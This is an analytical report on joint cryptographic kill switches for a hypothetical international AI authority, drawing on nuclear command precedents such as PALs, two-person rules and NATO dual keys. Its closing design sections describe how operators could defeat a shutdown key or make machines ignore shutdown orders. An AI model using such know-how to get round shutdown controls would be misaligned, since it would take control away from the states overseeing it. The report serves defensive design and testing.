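# Joint keys over an international AI authority: threshold control, two-person rules and how they fail

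## What it means for states to hold keys over a shared system

An international AI authority is a hypothetical body that states would create to enforce an agreement on advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and that would run computers, models or chip controls to do so. None exists as of December 2026. Such an authority would control some of the most valuable computing equipment in the world, so states might want to keep a joint power to switch its systems off. They could do this by splitting a cryptographic key among several member states, the key-holding states, so that no government could use the key alone but enough of them together could stop the machines. Nobody has built such an arrangement for AI, so the case for and against it rests on design arguments and on comparisons with things already under joint control, such as nuclear weapons.

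### What such an authority might run

Published proposals differ in how much machinery they would give an authority. The least would be a system of permits for chips. Developers train and run advanced AI on thousands of specialised chips at a time, and in 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that work only with a valid "operating license". Whoever issued the licences would decide which chips ran. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, versions of the technology already exist, but the think tank thought they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to get round them, and that countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate to ensure every cutting-edge chip had the mechanism.

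An authority could also watch data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor how their owners use them. The treaty would forbid training runs that take more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations in total), require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones alone. The plan does not require the authority to build an advanced model of its own.

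Under the most ambitious proposals, the authority would train the most capable models in the world, and its members would agree not to compete with it. The disruption a shutdown causes depends heavily on which functions the states have given the authority. If key holders stop only the authority's own model, everyone else's computing carries on. If they withdraw chip permits, they may also stop the ordinary services that hospitals and banks run on the same chips, so they will hesitate longer before doing it.

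Existing institutions are far from any of this. The United Nations has a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which gives every country a voice, and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which gives them common evidence. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) describes both as means of building cooperation, and neither runs any chips. In September 2026, leaders and ministers of 20 countries, with the president of the European Commission, asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution". *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of Finland's office, proposes that the institution set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds, but does not list a power to stop anything.

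On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Two weeks earlier, a group of governments and AI companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which neither the United States nor China joined (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026).

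A joint switch gives states an alternative to sabotage, since a government that can shut down an AI system has less reason to attack it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that a state which fears a rival's AI project will sabotage it, by hacking or, in the extreme, by bombing data centres. They think this threat already deters bids for dominance. They list "joint off-switches", as the multilateral counterpart of sabotage, among the things that could steady such a standoff, but they mention the idea only in passing and offer no design.

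### Keys, signatures and thresholds

A cryptographic key is a long number that its holder keeps secret. The holder can use it to encrypt a file, turning the contents into meaningless data, and later to recover the original. Someone without the key can't read the file, because trying every possible number would take even the fastest computers far too long.

The other use is the digital signature, which needs two mathematically linked numbers: a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. The signer uses a formula to compute a third number, the signature, from the message and the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message. The check fails if someone changes even one character of the message, and in practice nobody can compute a valid signature without the private key. An engineer can therefore store the public key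 in a machine and design the machine to carry out only commands that have a valid signature. A shutdown order is a signed command that makes a running system stop.

The two uses give different kinds of control. Once someone has decrypted a file, they can copy it, and the key no longer controls access to the copy. A signature authorizes one command, and a well-designed machine will require a new signature for the next.

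An m-of-n threshold lets any m of n key holders act together and prevents any smaller group from acting. With seven states and a threshold of five, any five can produce a valid signature, but any three can block one by withholding their shares of the key, because only four states remain. In general, the smallest group that can block a signature has n − m + 1 members. Raising m makes it harder for a faction to misuse the key but easier for a faction to block its use. Cryptographers can build the rule into the mathematics, so that too few shares reveal nothing about the key and the rule does not depend on an official counting votes honestly.

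A threshold applies to a particular act. The same seven states could require five signatures to start a large training run and two to stop one, so calling an authority "under 5-of-7 control" means little without saying what the five can do.

### A legal right and a technical power

A treaty can give member states the right to order a shutdown, but someone at the authority has to receive the order, accept that it is valid and carry it out. If the staff refuse, the states are left with courts, sanctions and the budget. With a technical power to shut the machine down, the states can stop it whether or not its operators agree.

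A government can have the right to shut down a shared system or the ability to do so without having both. The state hosting a data centre can send police to the building or have the utility cut the electricity, even if the treaty forbids it. A distant member may have an unquestioned right to demand a shutdown but no way to carry it out. A state that holds a key but has no clear right to use it may hesitate when a shutdown is needed, since the other members could treat it as an attack.

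So far governments have mostly obtained promises. Developers who signed the Paris Call promised to put in place fail-safe mechanisms "to shut down model operations within their control", according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The company still controls the shutdown, and a government that wants one has to ask. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted more at the Bridgetown summit where Guterres made his appeal. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reported that she agreed her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to an AI company's models in an emergency, and said it had to be a condition of the sale. Such a switch would protect only one customer, while the model kept running for everyone else.

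Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, use "Off Switch" to mean the whole technical, legal and institutional apparatus that the world would need to halt dangerous AI development on demand. This covers much more than a switch on one authority's computers, and they list the features it would need among their open research questions. They are right to group the legal and technical parts under one term, because if a treaty gives states the right to stop the machines but no way to do it, whoever runs the machines still decides whether they stop.

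### Four things that "disable" can mean

If a treaty lets some number of states "disable" the authority's systems, its drafters could mean any of four acts with quite different effects.

They might mean stopping the chips. Chips that need a valid authorization stop computing when key holders revoke or decline to renew it, which also stops every model running on them. This is the most direct of the four, but it works only on chips that have the mechanism. The model files also survive and can be run again on any hardware outside the scheme.

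States can hold a key to the models themselves by locking their weights. A model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. If the authority stores them only in encrypted form and the states hold the key, nobody can load the model without the states' consent. This is good protection against future use but poor protection in a present emergency, because it doesn't stop a copy that is already running. Chips need usable weights to compute, so a running copy has already been unlocked. The lock also can't recover a copy that someone has stolen in readable form.

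Cutting off a data centre means taking away its electricity, cooling or network lines. Without a network, the model may keep computing inside the building but can't reach anything outside. Without power, it stops. Both steps require physical control of the site rather than cryptography, so the location of the buildings matters a great deal. A large system may also run in many buildings at once. According to Axios, today's companies can turn off individual servers but have "no single plug to pull".

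Finally, states can end the authority's mandate, either by revoking it or by letting the treaty lapse. The authority then loses its legal standing, its budget and its right to be obeyed, though the machines keep running until someone turns them off. Ending the mandate may be the most important remedy in the long run against an institution that outlives its purpose, but it does nothing to stop a government that has just seized a data centre.

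### MacAskill's plan for nine founding states

The philosopher William MacAskill combines several of these ideas in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, published by the research organisation Forethought in January 2026. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. MacAskill models the project on Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that ran early communications satellites, and calls it "Intelsat for AGI". It would contract one or more companies to build AGI and pay for much larger training runs than they would otherwise undertake. Members would need its approval to train any model of their own with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, a threshold a thousand times higher than the one at which Scher and colleagues would ban training outright.

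Nine countries would be founding members. Five belong to the Five Eyes intelligence partnership: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to the supply of advanced chips. China could join later as an ordinary member. MacAskill admits that the group doesn't represent the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get any international control.

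| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Countries in good standing, as a reserve | 10% |
| Later buyers, including companies | 23% |

Votes are held in proportion to equity, except that companies get none. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

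The other eight founders would hold only 15% of the equity among them and could seldom outvote anyone, so the plan mainly protects them through shared control of the data centres and model weights. The data centres would be spread across several founding countries, with half of the capacity in the United States, and the leadership of every founder would have access to kill switches. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and distribute the parts among the founders, so that decrypting them would require at least two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. MacAskill says both measures guard against defection by the United States, for instance if it took full control of the data centres once AGI existed. New Zealand counts for as much as the United States in the allocation of keys and when the founders give their separate consent to a major decision, but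 for far less in votes by equity.

MacAskill specifies a threshold for the weights but not for the kill switches. "Access" to the switches might mean that any one founder can shut everything down. The switch would then work even if seven governments were bribed or afraid, but a single hacked or panicking government could halt the whole project. Or it might mean that the founders must act together. If all nine had to agree, the United States could keep the machines running by declining to take part, and the switch would be useless in the case for which MacAskill wants it. Whatever the right threshold is, a shutdown cannot require American consent.

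MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept the kill switches, and suggests a milder variant in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy its own fraction if it thinks others are breaking the agreement. This would settle who may act, and would also leave the American share of the chips intact.

MacAskill presents the note as work in progress from a line of research that he does not plan to continue, and describes it as "almost certainly off-base in the specifics". The draft treaty that Forethought printed with it keeps the two-thirds vote for major decisions but omits the founders' separate consent, the kill switches and the divided weights. The treaty is an interim arrangement and requires a definitive one within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner.

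## Deciding what must always work and what must never happen

The kill switches in MacAskill's plan would have to work if the United States seized the project, yet a single hacked or panicking government shouldn't be able to halt it without cause. Nuclear planners have long faced a similar problem, since they want a weapon to work every time the president orders its use and never otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver named this the always/never dilemma.

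### The dilemma in nuclear command

In *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, Feaver (2017) told a US Senate committee why a government wants nuclear weapons that always work when ordered and never detonate otherwise. If an enemy thinks a surprise attack could leave American forces unable to respond, it has a strong reason to strike first in a crisis. The United States therefore spends enormous sums on communications that can survive an attack. But a single accidental or unauthorized detonation could start a war that ends civilization, so engineers also fit weapons with sensors that block detonation unless the weapon has moved as it would in an intended flight.

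The demands conflict because a measure that serves one can weaken the other. A president can give commanders advance permission to fire so an enemy can't prevent retaliation by cutting them off from Washington, but then more people can fire by mistake or without good reason. A lock stops a thief, but it also stops a rightful user who hasn't received the code. Feaver says that a system that can't act when ordered fails "impotent". He thinks no single balance is right for all times. The political scientist Scott Sagan, quoted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, goes further and writes that political leaders have asked the military commands "to do the impossible".

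Engineers can estimate the risk of accidents. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* sets a limit of one in a billion on the chance that a weapon detonates prematurely during its lifetime in normal conditions. For an accident such as a plane crash, the limit is one in a million. On the "always" side, the military estimates the probability that crews will receive a valid order and do everything needed to carry it out, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026). The chance that a general, an ally or a thief will deliberately get round a safeguard is much harder to estimate, because people who meet an obstacle look for another way.

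### Kennedy's locks

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. The United States developed it mainly because of the weapons it had stationed in Europe, some assigned to the forces of its NATO allies. American policy left the decision to use them to the president, but according to the National Security Archive, President Kennedy wondered whether control of the weapons assigned to allies "actually conformed to law". Officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon or that a psychotic might try to fire one. Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons to the allies until plans for locks were under way.

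In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No 160* (1962), Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons sent to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them. An attached memo from Jerome Wiesner, his science adviser, listed four possible aims in order of technical difficulty:

1. to stop one deranged person;
2. to meet the legal and political requirements of American control;
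3. to stop American or allied troops from using weapons without permission in a crisis or in combat;
4. to make a weapon useless to anyone who seized it by force.

Wiesner thought the available locks would probably stop a deranged individual and would deter unauthorized use by troops. The locks could not fully achieve the fourth aim, which would need a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock. Wiesner expected the programme to cost about $23 million and to finish by August 1964.

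The military strongly opposed the idea. According to *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004), officers resented the suggestion that they couldn't be trusted and feared that locks would make the weapons less reliable. Wiesner's memo addressed the second worry. Any level of command could hold the code, and in an emergency the government could release it to the American custodian in the field. The weapon would then be as ready as it had been without a lock, but also as poorly protected. Bellovin writes that the generals were won over because they could put locked weapons near the front line with less fear that Soviet troops would capture and use them.

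Fitting the locks took far longer than Wiesner had estimated, even though the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) put the programme ahead of almost everything else. Bellovin found that some weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no PAL in 1974. That year the army and air force of one of those countries apparently confronted each other over American weapons. In 1981, half of the PALs in use were still mechanical combination locks.

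The details of a modern PAL are secret, but Bellovin inferred a likely design from public documents. A weapon needs high-voltage electricity to set off its detonators, and the PAL probably controls switches on that path. A tamper-resistant skin keeps an intruder from bypassing the switches, and too many wrong codes disable the weapon permanently. The lock doesn't store the code in a form that a thief could recover by taking it apart. Bellovin advises designers of other locks to find the one path that every use must take, and block it.

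A separate device guards against accidents. It keeps electricity from the detonators until it receives a particular pattern of pulses, which lightning or a fire is extremely unlikely to produce. The pattern isn't secret, because the device only has to prevent accidental detonation. A PAL has to stop people who could look up a published code, so its protection depends on who knows the code.

### The dispute over eight zeros

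Bruce Blair served in the early 1970s in a crew that could launch Minuteman missiles from an underground control centre in the United States, and he later became a critic of American nuclear policy. In January 2004 he asked Robert McNamara, Kennedy's former secretary of defense, about the locks on these missiles. McNamara said he had personally seen to their installation. Blair (2004), in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, recounts telling him that the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the part of the Air Force that ran the missiles, had set the code to 00000000. Crews following the launch checklist had to make sure that no digit other than zero had been dialled in. McNamara replied that he was "absolutely shocked and outraged".

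Blair thought SAC had worried less about an unauthorized launch than about a lock that might interfere with an authorized one. If he is right, the people responsible for making sure an authorized launch would always work had disabled a safeguard that their superiors wanted in order to prevent unauthorized ones, and had left it visibly in place.

The Air Force denied this in a statement for Congress, saying that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile. According to Commonplace Facts (2020), the statement also said that the crew must first unlock the missile, and two separate control centres must then command it to launch, using codes that neither centre stores.

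Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own manuals. According to the 1973 manual, the code switches were set to 00000000 under normal conditions, and its launch checklist had no step for entering any other code. Under the 1978 version, crews had to insert an unlock code. According to an official history of SAC for 1977, which Blair quotes, the procedure changed because SAC needed to remove the unlock code from the control centres and install panels that would work only with a code sent in the launch order. Blair accused the Air Force of describing the newer procedure to Congress as if crews had used it throughout the 1970s.

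These documents strongly support Blair's central claim that, before 1977, crews needed no secret from outside to unlock their missiles. They do not show that one officer could have launched a missile alone, because the other launch procedures still applied. They also don't establish why SAC chose the zeros or who approved them. McNamara was recalling events from about forty years earlier. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) shows that officials were still waiting for a feasibility report before deciding whether to lock these missiles.

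Blair's account fits a general pattern that Feaver calls the "paradox of control". The more tightly commanders restrict their subordinates, the more reason subordinates have to work around the restrictions to do their jobs. Commanders may not know about the workarounds, or may not understand their effects. Feaver says that reviews of nuclear command found problems with the rules and the people more often than with the equipment.

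### Two people in the bunker, one in the White House

Under the two-person rule, no one may perform a critical act without a second authorized person taking part. The Department of Defense requires at least two screened people who know the task whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon, and each must be able to notice if the other does something wrong. In a Minuteman control centre, both crew members check a launch order against a code that they keep in a safe with two locks, and both must turn their keys.

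A two-person rule requires both people to be awake. Blair says that crew members had long slept on duty, in violation of the rule, and that the Air Force ignored it. In the 1970s SAC wanted to save money by employing fewer crews, who would have to return to duty more often, and it decided to let one member nap during a shift. It needed a technical safeguard to make up for the relaxed rule, so in 1977 it installed the new panels, which gave the Minuteman force a working code lock.

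The Soviet Union relied more on people. Bellovin reports that when the United States offered it PAL technology in 1971, the Soviets declined, saying they preferred "people watching people who watched still other people". They divided control among the military, the KGB (the security service) and a political officer. Three people with different employers are a better check than three from the same unit, who may share a commander and bad habits.

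The American rule doesn't extend to the president. In *NC3 Decision Making*, a study of who should control nuclear weapons, Wellerstein (2019) found that the president alone could order their use. The secretary of defense was mainly an adviser, and a determined president could bypass him. Officers check that the order really comes from the president, but nobody else has to agree with it. They might refuse an order they thought illegal or insane, but Wellerstein saw no sign of a formal procedure for dealing with a president who insisted.

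Wellerstein examines several reasons for leaving the launch decision to one person. He takes seriously the concerns that a president may have very little time and that, if a launch needed several people's consent, an enemy might hope to prevent it by killing one of them. Blair said a president would have no more than 10 minutes to decide whether to fire land-based missiles during a Russian attack, according to The Japan Times (2017). Wellerstein is less convinced that only one person can be decisive, and he points out that civilian control doesn't require a single decision-maker, because two civilians could share the power.

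He himself thinks it is dangerous to give the decision to any one person. He asks those who trust the military to stop a reckless president why they don't make that veto official, since an informal one adds uncertainty to a crisis. The proposals he reviews range from requiring the consent of one cabinet member to requiring a declaration of war by Congress. Small groups can act faster, but their members may talk each other into a mistake. In large groups, each member may leave the responsibility to the others, and the process may become unworkable.

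One of these proposals, by Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter, would require the president to get the agreement of the next two people in the line of succession. If they couldn't be reached in time, the president could act alone. This exception protects the "always" requirement against an attack that kills or isolates the other two, but it also gives a president who wants to act alone a reason to make sure they can't be reached.

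Other countries divide the authority to order a strike, at least on paper. In Russia, as Wellerstein understands it, the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff each carry a communications case, and at least two of them must authorize a strike. This would be a 2-of-3 threshold, though he couldn't establish whether the president had to be one of the two. China is believed to require the agreement of the heads of two committees, but in 2019 the same man headed both, so he could decide alone. Israel may require both the prime minister and the defence minister to agree, and another minister to take part if one politician holds both posts. An international AI authority with state key holders would need a similar precaution to prevent one government from controlling two keys.

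### Two systems that need opposite things

None of the sources used here applies the always/never dilemma to an international AI authority. The comparison is this report's own, and it needs adapting because an authority under joint keys would have two systems to get right. Its enforcement system should always act against a state that is breaking the agreement and never against an innocent one. The member states' off-switch should always stop an authority that someone has captured, meaning taken over for their own purposes, and should never block proper enforcement against a violator. Each system can fail in two ways, as these imaginary cases illustrate.

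| Error | What goes wrong | A possible case |
|---|---|---|
| Missed violation | The authority doesn't stop a real violator. | A state trains a forbidden model in a hidden data centre while other members argue about the evidence. |
| Wrongful enforcement | The authority punishes an innocent state. | Inspectors mistake a large weather simulation for AI training and withdraw permits from chips that hospitals also use. |
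| Failed shutdown | The states can't stop a captured authority. | A host state seizes the main data centre, and its allies refuse to sign a shutdown order. |
| Wrongful shutdown | The states stop an authority that is doing its job. | A state that is about to lose its chip permits persuades friendly key holders to switch the authority off. |

A wrongful shutdown can cause a missed violation, because an authority whose machines are off can't enforce anything. A failed shutdown can lead to wrongful enforcement, because whoever has captured the authority can use its powers against innocent states. The rules the states choose for the off-switch therefore also affect how well enforcement works.

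Suppose seven states hold keys and any two can shut down the authority. A violator with a key needs only one other key holder's help to escape enforcement. If the states raise the threshold to five, the violator needs help from four others, but any three states can now block a shutdown. A key-holding state that has captured the authority therefore needs only two others to withhold their shares, and it may be able to bribe or frighten them. No threshold removes both dangers, but the states can reduce them by choosing key holders that are unlikely to serve the same interests.

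They could also give the authority less power. If it can inspect data centres but can't disable chips, a government gains little by capturing it, and the off-switch matters less. But the authority will then find it harder to stop a state that ignores its inspectors.

A failed shutdown may do more harm than a wrongful one. Unlike a ballistic missile launch, a wrongful shutdown can be reversed, because states can restart the data centre. But if the authority runs some of the most capable models in the world, a government that captures it might soon become too powerful for anyone to remove. These are good reasons to accept some wrongful shutdowns in return for fewer failed ones. The case is weaker if the same switch disables chips that other people depend on, or if a violator needs only a short gap in enforcement to finish a forbidden training run. Frequent wrongful shutdowns would also weaken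 deterrence, because a state that expected its friends to switch off the authority would have less reason to obey the rules.

### Speed, silence and the number of keys

Time pressure explains much of the American preference for one decision-maker, and an AI authority would often have more time. A large training run usually takes weeks or months, so the authority could spend several days checking evidence and hearing from the accused state before acting. A captured data centre would be more urgent because the people inside might be able to copy the model weights within hours.

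States could deal with this by letting two of them order a short pause and requiring five to extend it. Feaver favours nuclear reforms that give leaders more time to think without disabling the arsenal, and a pause would serve a similar purpose. But a violator's friends could order one pause after another. A limit on repeated pauses would prevent this, but someone who had captured the authority could then try to wait until the pauses ran out.

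Designers must also decide what the machines do when they receive no valid message, perhaps because someone has cut the network. If the machines keep running, enforcement continues through the interruption, but they also keep serving anyone who has captured the authority. If they stop, capturing the authority is less useful, but a violator can halt enforcement by jamming communications.

The same problem affects any rule that lowers the number of keys needed for a shutdown in an emergency. Such a rule could let the remaining states stop a captured authority after an attack had disabled some of the key holders. But it also gives a violator with a few allies among the key holders a reason to attack the others. It would be safer to keep the number fixed and give each state a reliable backup for its share.

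The authority's staff would be in much the same position as SAC. Their governments would judge them by whether they caught violators, and they might see the off-switch mainly as something that could break the system at the worst moment. They could keep a spare copy of the key, or program the machines to ignore a shutdown order until a manager confirmed it. The member states would still hold their shares of the key and might believe for years that the shares worked. The generals changed their minds about PALs, which suggests that staff would resist less if the keys also helped them, for example by making stolen model weights useless to a thief.

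Even so, states should not rely on the staff's assurances. In 1973, an inspector could have discovered the problem in minutes by asking a Minuteman crew to show how they would unlock a missile without a code from outside. The states could sometimes order a real shutdown of some of an AI authority's machines without warning, and check that they stopped. They could also send an order with too few signatures and check that the machines ignored it. The shutdown test would interrupt part of the authority's monitoring, so the states would need to keep its timing secret from anyone who might exploit the gap.

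## Checking the plan against nuclear weapons under shared control

The closest precedents for joint keys over an AI authority are the nuclear missiles the United States placed in Europe from 1958, a joint nuclear-armed fleet that NATO members planned in the 1960s but never built, and the Soviet nuclear weapons that ended up in four countries in 1991. In each case, some governments had or wanted a veto over weapons that a stronger partner controlled. The eight smaller founders in MacAskill's plan would be in much the same position with the United States.

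### Two keys to one missile

After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, European governments worried that the United States would hesitate to defend them once Soviet missiles could reach American cities. That December, NATO agreed to station American missiles in Europe. Britain took Thor missiles, and Italy and Turkey took similar missiles called Jupiters. The host country's troops operated the missile, while American officers kept control of the warhead. A launch therefore needed both governments to agree, which makes this "dual key" a 2-of-2 threshold.

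Either government could block a launch of these missiles by doing nothing. But the host couldn't order a launch alone, and its refusal had no effect on the thousands of American weapons based elsewhere. The dual key let a host government keep its own territory from becoming a launch site, but gave it much less control over whether a nuclear war would start.

Even that veto depended on soldiers obeying their own government, because a state doesn't really control a key if the officer who keeps it takes orders from someone else. *No Annihilation Without Representation*, Michaels's history of how NATO expected to decide on nuclear use, describes a worry that European units might fire on the orders of NATO's supreme commander in Europe, an American general, without first asking their own governments.

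The dual key in Italy at first covered only the Jupiter missiles, and the Italian government wanted the same right over every nuclear weapon on its soil. American officials offered a vague formula about procedures that the supreme commander would establish. The Italians weren't satisfied, and the United States conceded.

By the end of 1963 the missiles were gone from all three countries. To settle the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy had secretly promised the Soviet Union that he would withdraw the ones in Turkey, and the Turkish government had no part in the deal. Turkey could use its key to prevent a launch, but the key gave it no say in whether the missiles stayed.

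NATO still shares nuclear weapons in a similar way. American troops guard bombs at bases in several European countries, and allied pilots would drop some of them in a war if the US president released them. Either country can block such a mission, the United States by refusing to release the bomb or the ally by refusing to fly it.

Britain considered returning to dual keys in 1983, when American cruise missiles were about to arrive. According to Michaels, British officials decided against asking because it would imply that they had lost confidence in the United States, and because Italy would then want a key too. They relied instead on a promise that the two governments would decide jointly. They also had some practical leverage, since the crews planned to drive the missiles off their bases before firing and would need help from the British authorities. But this was a weak veto, because the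 crews could also launch from inside the bases. States that want keys to an AI authority should probably ask for them when they found it, because asking wouldn't imply distrust of any particular member if every member gets a key from the start.

### A promise to consult

Most NATO members had no key and had to rely on promises that the United States would consult them. The Athens Guidelines, which the allies approved in May 1962, made the promise depend on the kind of attack:

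- After a Soviet nuclear attack, the allies accepted that there would be very little chance to consult.
- After a large conventional attack, they expected consultation to take place.
- In response to a smaller or more ambiguous attack, any decision to use nuclear weapons would be subject to prior consultation.

Nobody defined a procedure, and two months later General Maxwell Taylor, soon to be the most senior American officer, told Kennedy that NATO had never officially settled how its council would decide.

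In 1968 NATO's secretary general, Manlio Brosio, sent the members a questionnaire asking, among other things, who would make the final decision. The United States chose not to answer. Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, explained to Brosio that detailed procedures might paralyse the decision-maker and tempt the Soviets to test the alliance. American officials also rejected a Canadian and British suggestion to give NATO's council a veto after the president had released the weapons. They argued that an enemy could then prevent a nuclear response by destroying a single channel of communication. In 1974 Donald Rumsfeld told a NATO meeting that consultation wasn't meant to produce a collective view.

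The American argument is strong for weapons that deter only if an enemy expects them to be used. Some West German officials partly agreed with it. They wanted influence over weapons fired from or at their territory, but they feared that a slow decision would let the war destroy the German interior, and they thought that "several fingers on the 'safety catch'" would make deterrence less credible. Not every government wanted the responsibility. In the 1950s, members of the Danish government worried that if voters knew Denmark could influence a nuclear decision, they would press the government hard to oppose it. Some states might decline a key to an AI authority for the same reason.

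A promise to consult "if time permits" is a poor substitute for a veto, because the government that wants to act also judges whether there is time. An AI authority that is only required to consult its members before deploying a model can skip the consultation, leaving them to protest afterwards. It has to wait for them if the model won't load without their key shares.

In NATO's exercises, messages between commanders and capitals were slow, and military staff usually played the politicians. During a 1968 exercise, one participant saw staff officers trying to make their requests sound desperate enough for leaders to approve. Key-holding states would also find it hard to judge such requests if they learned about emergencies only from the authority's own staff.

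### The fleet that nobody could agree how to fire

In the early 1960s American officials promoted a more ambitious idea, the Multilateral Force. NATO would own a fleet of ships armed with nuclear missiles, and each ship would have a crew from several countries. Allies without nuclear weapons, above all West Germany, would get a share in the fleet and so have less reason to build their own weapons. A mixed crew would also make it hard for any one government to seize a ship, since some of the sailors would owe that government no loyalty.

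The allies could not agree on who would give the order to fire. If the members had to be unanimous, an enemy could disable the whole force by frightening one of them. If a majority was enough, the United States' own weapons might be used against its wishes. Michaels describes several attempts to find a rule in between, for this fleet or for NATO's nuclear forces more generally.

| Proposal | Who would decide | Difficulty |
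|---|---|---|
| Klaus Knorr, a nuclear strategist, 1963 | All 15 members by consensus in peacetime, and five of them by majority in war | Three states without nuclear weapons could outvote the United States and Britain. |
| Lauris Norstad, shortly after retiring as supreme commander | The United States, Britain, France, West Germany and possibly two rotating members, by majority | A state that lost the vote could withhold its nuclear forces, except those already committed to NATO. |
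| Dirk Stikker, NATO secretary general, 1962 | All members with weighted votes, or a restricted group | The United States accepted neither version. |

The United States would not give up its veto over a launch, and with that veto in place the force would give the other allies little that they didn't already have. By the mid-1960s NATO had abandoned the search for shared weapons. In December 1966 it created the Nuclear Planning Group, which discussed nuclear policy in peacetime but had no substantive role in deciding whether to fire.

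Norstad's rule for dissenters resembles MacAskill's milder variant, under which each founder could destroy only its own chips. This kind of rule is easier to negotiate than a veto over the whole system, and it protects the dissenter from complicity, but it doesn't stop anyone else from going ahead.

An off-switch should be somewhat easier to agree on than a rule for firing missiles. The Multilateral Force raised the possibility of allies starting a nuclear war with American weapons. With a joint off-switch, the worst they could do by themselves is stop machines that the United States wanted to keep running, though that could still be very damaging.

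### The Soviet arsenal in four countries

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, its roughly 29,000 nuclear weapons were spread across Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. Ukraine had the world's third-largest arsenal on its territory. This arsenal included 176 long-range missiles with 1,240 warheads, 44 bombers and some 2,600 shorter-range weapons, according to *Non-Proliferation and State Succession* (Budjeryn, 2022), a study based on archives and interviews in the former Soviet Union and the United States.

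The physical spread of the weapons hardly affected who could fire them. The Soviet command system was highly centralized, with underground cables running from the missile bases to Moscow. Three briefcases connected the top leaders to the network that sent launch orders. Budjeryn's dissertation, *The Power of the NPT* (2016), describes electronic locks on the warheads and systems that raised an alarm if anyone tried to bypass them.

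The briefcases gave little protection against someone who seized power at the centre. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow President Mikhail Gorbachev and reportedly took his briefcase. The general in charge of the land-based missiles lowered their alert level, apparently so that the plotters couldn't launch them. The safeguard was an officer who controlled the missiles and chose not to cooperate, which designers can't count on.

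The republics saw that control of the centre mattered. That autumn Russia's vice-president, Aleksandr Rutskoi, proposed that Russia should be able to veto launches from its territory, because the Soviet government still held the codes. In November Nursultan Nazarbaev, the president of Kazakhstan, called for dual control so that his country wouldn't become a "nuclear hostage" of Moscow. By the end of the year Gorbachev had handed his briefcase to the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, so only the other three republics still needed a veto.

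The agreements that founded the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a loose association of former Soviet republics, seemed to give them one. Article 6 of the first agreement, signed in Minsk on 8 December, provides for a joint command and "joint control over nuclear weapons" in the English text circulated in the Council of Europe's *Agreements establishing the Commonwealth of Independent States* (1994), but leaves the procedure to a later agreement. Budjeryn translates the same phrase as "single control", and an agreement of 30 December refers to "unified control" in the version quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. Joint control suggests that several governments decide, whereas single control may mean that one does. A treaty on an AI authority would need to avoid such phrases and state how many signatures each act requires.

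The four states with weapons on their territory signed a more specific agreement in Almaty on 21 December. Under Article 4, as Budjeryn describes it, the Russian president would decide on any use "with the approval" of the other leaders, following a procedure they would develop together. On paper, this was close to a unanimity rule. Interfax (2021) also reports that the Russian president needed the other leaders' agreement, but a summary of Article 4 printed with the Council of Europe's text mentions only his decision. Kazakhstan was less willing than the others to treat this agreement as final. Nazarbaev told reporters that a separate agreement would settle the question of his country's strategic weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Won't Launch 1st Strike, 4 States Pledge*.

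Yeltsin had already decided that the promise would amount to consultation by telephone. Five days before the Almaty meeting, he told the American secretary of state, James Baker, that joint control of the nuclear button would be impossible and that each of the other leaders would get a special telephone. He said they didn't understand how these things worked and would be "satisfied with having telephones". Nazarbaev later told French officials that Yeltsin had also issued a decree allowing Russia to skip the consultations in an emergency. The text of the decree isn't available, but an exception for emergencies would cover almost any decision to use nuclear weapons.

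The other leaders had a right to refuse but no device to enforce a refusal. Stanislau Shushkevich, a nuclear physicist and the speaker of the Belarusian parliament, admitted this in 1993 when he told its members that they had "nothing to do with these weapons". In May of that year, the CIS strategic command dissolved and Russia's defence ministry took legal charge of an arsenal that Moscow had controlled all along.

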